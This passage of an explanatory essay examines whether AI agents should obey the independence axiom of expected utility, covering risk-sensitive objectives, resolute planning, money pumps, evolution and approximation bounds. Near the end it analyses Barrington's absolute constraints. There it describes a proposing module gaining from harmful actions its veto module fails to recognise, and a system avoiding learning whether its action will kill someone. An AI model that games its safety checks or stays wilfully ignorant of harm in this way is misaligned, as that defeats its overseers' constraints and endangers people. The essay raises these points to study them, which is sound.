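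It needs translation because it also ignores reward already collected. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, and it can take 40 for certain or toss a coin for 100 or nothing. If it has nothing so far, it takes the 40, which gives a utility of 6.3, against an expected utility of 5 for the toss. If it already has 1,000, it prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of 32.4, against 32.2 for the certain 40. An algorithm that ignores reward already collected can't make both choices.

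Marthe and colleagues proved that, among continuous measures, only the expected total and the exponential utility

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × total reward)]

pass both tests, apart from measures that rank everything the same way. The agent seeks risk if λ is positive and avoids it if λ is negative. Tracking the whole distribution of rewards instead of the average, as some newer algorithms do, doesn't add to the list. With discounting, exponential utility drops out too.

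The theorem gives developers a reason to prefer objectives that satisfy independence, but it also excludes most expected-utility rules. Some developers have still trained systems on distorted means, which violate independence and weight outcomes by rank, as Yaari's dual theory does. Marthe and colleagues note that such training isn't guaranteed to find the best result as measured by the distorted mean, but that in some experiments the systems learned faster and earned more reward on average.

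### What a larger memory makes possible

An agent can optimize many more objectives if it keeps track of its past reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this running total the agent's stock, and proves that step-by-step planning with it can maximize any expected utility when the number of steps is limited and there is no discounting. For example, the agent with the square-root utility can then compare totals of 1,040 with totals of 1,000 or 1,100.

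Their theorem still requires a property close to independence, which they call indifference to mixtures. But a method that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011 avoids this requirement by adding an extra search. The method optimizes conditional value-at-risk, the average over a given share of the worst outcomes.

Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the average payoff in their worst half, meaning the least favorable 50% of the probability. Given a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, it takes the $3, because the worst half of the gamble averages only $2.40. Now suppose a coin toss comes first, where heads pays $10 and tails leads to the same choice. The worst half of the whole lottery is now everything after tails, where the gamble averages $3.20, so the agent plans to gamble. This reversal violates independence, because heads pays $10 whichever option the agent plans to take.

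To find its plan, the agent minimizes its expected shortfall below a target and searches for the target with the highest score, which here is the target minus twice the expected shortfall. When the choice stands alone, the best target is $3. When the coin toss comes first, $4 is among the best targets, and the gamble then falls short by $0.80 on average, against $1 for the sure $3. For any fixed target, the agent maximizes an expected utility, but it violates independence because its target depends on the whole problem. If it remembers the target and its past reward, it carries out its plan as a resolute agent would.

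Designers sometimes have good reason to want a system that violates independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest maximizing the average over the best outcomes when a system searches for something like a faster algorithm, because people can discard its bad solutions without harm. They compare this with the optimism in AlphaTensor, a 2022 system that searched for ways to multiply matrices.

Marthe and colleagues note that algorithms that store past reward need much more computing resources in practice. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out the smallest memory an agent needs when its preferences depend on its history. The agent can treat two histories as the same if they lead to the same present state, it values each future plan the same after either history, and both conditions still hold whenever the two histories continue in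 the same way. An agent whose tastes depend on its habits may then need to store only a measure of habit, not a list of everything it has consumed.

This memory covers only what actually happened. One of Haskell's axioms says that one plan is at least as good as another if it will be at least as good after every possible next event. Since rankings made after an event can't depend on what the other events would have brought, the agent must rank the million and E the same way whether the 89% branch pays nothing or a million. Machina's agent ranks them differently in the two cases, so this memory isn't enough for it.

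### What an agent would gain by changing

An exploitable agent has reason to change only if it would lose less by changing than by being exploited. In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales considered the advantages and disadvantages of becoming an expected-utility maximizer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues list him among recent critics of the view that advanced AI systems will comply with expected utility theory. They add that the theory is of little use for predicting how AI systems will behave, and suggest studying the systems' mechanisms and the economic and evolutionary pressures on them instead.

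To see how the gains and losses can compare, suppose the agent with the square-root V will face Gustafsson's exploiter, who charges $10,000 to cancel an offer, and may also have to choose between A and B. The table uses the agent's original V to score the results of several possible changes to the agent.

| Change | Result with the exploiter | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None (sophisticated agent) | Pays and gets D less the fee: −0.829 | A: 1 |
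| Expected utility, with $5 million worth 1.3 | Gets D free: −0.819 | B: 0.92 |
| Expected utility, with $5 million worth 1.05 | Takes the million and gets C: −0.833 | A: 1 |
| Same V, but resolute | Gets D free: −0.819 | A: 1 |

If the agent converts to expected utility with $5 million worth 1.3, it saves the 0.01 fee but loses 0.08 when it has to choose between A and B. By its original standards, this conversion is worthwhile only if it expects to meet the exploiter more than eight times as often as it faces that choice. If it converts with $5 million worth 1.05, it no longer pays the exploiter, but it ends up with C, which it originally ranked below D minus the fee. Becoming resolute avoids both losses. An agent that can rewrite itself, as Omohundro imagined, therefore has more reason to become resolute than to adopt independence, unless storing and following plans takes too many resources.

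### Markets and evolution

Competition may protect an agent that violates independence. The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in 2007 that competitive markets protect people with unusual preferences from exploitation. In the fee scheme, for example, the exploiter buys E for far less than E's average payoff. If several buyers wanted E and cared only about average payoffs, they would bid the price up towards $4.5 million. Once the price had a utility above 1.134, the agent with the square-root V would rather plan to sell E than keep it, so it would welcome the offer that it previously paid to cancel. A lone exploiter could still charge the fee, but the agent has less reason to change where buyers compete.

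Competition can also work through growth, as agents whose wealth grows faster come to control a larger share of the total. This rewards good results, whether or not the agent obeys the independence axiom. In Peters's coin-tossing game, an expected-utility maximizer with utility linear in money stakes everything each round, so its wealth typically shrinks. An agent that stakes only a quarter of its wealth each round gets richer in the long run, whatever rule led it to that stake.

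Von Widekind (2008) examined whether preferences that violate expected utility could be evolutionarily stable. An example from biology shows how evolution can favour behaviour that looks like a violation. Suppose each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. A seed that sprouts early leaves four offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a seed that sprouts late leaves none in a wet year and four in a dry one. A lineage whose seeds all sprout early dies out in the first dry year. If each seed instead sprouts early or late at random, a large lineage roughly doubles every year. Yet randomizing does not change an individual seed's prospects, which are an even chance of four offspring or none either way.

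As with Wei Dai's two vaccines, the mixture helps only the group. Expected utility can still describe the lineage, but it cannot describe the seed if the outcomes are the number of its own offspring. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws a similar distinction between evolution's goal across generations and the goals an organism pursues in its lifetime. A developer that selected teams of AI agents by their joint results could likewise favour members that randomize.

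### Many small gambles

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, argued that an agent without the axiom will still act much like an expected-utility maximizer if it faces enough gambles. Like Thoma's later argument about risk-weighted utility, this relies on wins and losses cancelling out, but it covers any rule that meets certain conditions:

1. The agent has a utility function, fixed in advance, in which we can measure the mean and spread of each gamble.
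2. It values a gamble at almost its mean if the standard deviation is small enough relative to the mean.
3. It never prefers a gamble to getting the gamble's mean for certain.
4. It faces many independent gambles, and their means are all above some positive number β and their standard deviations below some number K.
5. It evaluates all the gambles together.

The combined mean of n such gambles is at least nβ, but their combined standard deviation is less than K√n. As n grows, the standard deviation therefore becomes tiny relative to the mean, and the agent values the whole package at almost its mean. If the agent refused gambles that made up more than a small share of the total, the remaining package would have a noticeably lower mean. By the third condition, the agent values that package at no more than its mean, so refusing would make it worse off.

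For a single tennis bet that gains £2 or loses £1, the standard deviation is three times the mean. For the total of 100 independent bets it is 30% of the mean, and for 10,000 it is 3%.

The second condition excludes very cautious rules. An agent that judges every package by its worst possible result would refuse 10,000 of these bets just as it would refuse one, because it could lose all of them. The fourth condition matters more for AI systems. Thousands of copies of one system may make thousands of decisions a day, but if they share a flaw, they can all fail together, and then their losses don't average out.

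The fifth condition requires the agent to look at its whole series of choices, as a resolute agent does, so the agent can still violate independence. The argument shows only that violations matter less when the risks are small and unrelated.

It also doesn't protect an agent from money pumps. Under Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that people who make the Allais choices would go back to expected utility if they faced many lotteries. Another replied that a money pump can work by trading the same tickets back and forth without anyone playing a gamble, so nothing averages out. They also cited work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which gamblers in Las Vegas lost money through inconsistent preferences. One of Lichtenstein's subjects refused to make his preferences consistent even after hearing how they could cost him money. These cases are evidence that people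 don't always abandon exploitable preferences once they understand the problem, though they don't directly concern independence.

### Constraints that training can reinforce

Developers may also want to train a system to violate independence. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute constraints, which forbid acts such as killing people no matter how much good those acts would do. If a system's goals favor killing millions of people, Barrington argues, the goals are much more likely to be wrong than the killing is to be right. A constraint might therefore prevent the worst results of flawed goals.

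The simplest version, which puts duties strictly before all other value, violates continuity but satisfies independence. It would forbid driving to the supermarket if that raised the risk of killing someone at all. Barrington therefore has the system round the expected breach of duty, so that very small risks count as zero and the system can weigh benefits. This rounding violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

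In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver with one bullet in its 100 chambers at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If it is in any other chamber, firing will only frighten her, and nobody is in danger. Suppose killing one person counts as a breach of size 1 and Ronnie rounds expected breaches to the nearest tenth. If he knew that the first chamber was loaded, he would have to refrain from firing, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to fire. But when he doesn't know, the expected breach is 0.01, which rounds to zero, and the lives he might save give him a reason to fire.

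Barrington defends this pattern as reasonable for someone who accepts absolute duties. But the pattern also gives Ronnie a reason not to look into the chamber, because if he looks he will never fire. Few designers would want a system that avoids finding out whether its action will kill someone. Rounding also lets a system split one forbidden risk into many permitted ones. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some risk, so the system must remember its past.

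Barrington describes two ways to train such a system. A developer could punish it for taking too much risk even when the result is good. For example, it would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller that kills half of those who take it, even if the patient recovers. Alternatively, one module could propose actions to maximize reward while another vetoes those that carry too much risk of breaching a duty.

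In either case, the system gets no reward for abandoning the constraint, so Barrington concludes that reward won't push it towards maximizing expected value. That is true of a correctly designed reward. But the module that proposes actions would also gain from finding harmful actions that the other module fails to recognize, and a company could remove the constraint if rivals without one got better results. Either change could eliminate the constraint without showing that it was irrational.

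### When violations are small

If these pressures reduce violations without removing them, expected utility might still be a good approximation. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, show how close the approximation would be. They measure a lottery's value much as Dekel does, by the chance of winning the best prize that the agent finds just as good as the lottery.

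Under expected utility, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose the value an agent assigns to a mixture is always within ε of that average. Chambers and Echenique prove that some expected-utility function then matches the agent's values for all sure prizes and differs from its value for any lottery with k > 1 possible prizes by less than (k − 1)ε.

Another theorem relaxes independence itself. If p and q are equally good, their mixtures with r must still be equally good, but the two mixing proportions can differ, as long as the difference is less than ε. If there are N prizes, some expected-utility function is then within N²ε of the agent's values.

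Their example uses the familiar pairs of lotteries over $3,000 and $4,000. Under a version of prospect theory fitted to people's choices, the agent shows the usual pattern, so it rejects the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second pair. Raising that chance to 27% makes it prefer the $3,000 lottery, so an adjustment of 0.02 removes this violation.

An ε of 0.02 would have to hold for all lotteries, not just these four, for the theorem to apply. With three possible outcomes, the bound would then be 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight or more, it would exceed 1 and be uninformative. With a thousand, ε would have to be below one in a million to keep the bound under 1. The first theorem is more useful here because its bound for a simple gamble doesn't depend on how many other outcomes exist.

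An agent whose values are close to an expected-utility maximizer's can still choose differently when the maximizer's preference is weak. For lotteries with prizes of $0, $1 million and $5 million, the values of Gul's disappointment-averse agent with β = 3 are never more than about 0.044 from those of an expected-utility maximizer that assigns the same values to the sure prizes. If the maximizer prefers one lottery by more than twice this distance, or 0.088, Gul's agent prefers it too. But the maximizer prefers C to D by only 0.002, and Gul's agent chooses D.

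An observer who treated Gul's agent as an expected-utility maximizer would therefore mispredict only fairly close decisions. But an exploiter can seek out those decisions, and the agent would still pay up to $5,200 in the fee scheme. Whether 0.044 is small also depends on the prizes, because on this scale it equals moving 4.4 percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. That matters a great deal if the worst outcome is a disaster.

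Some violations have no fixed bound. Chambers and Echenique show that this is true of Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, where the violation grows in proportion to the stakes. With Ellsberg's urn and utility linear in money, a $1 bet on black and a $1 bet on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case, but together they are worth $0.67. With $1 million bets, the difference is about $667,000. Expected utility may therefore be a poor approximation for systems that avoid unknown odds, such as the large models that Bini and colleagues tested.
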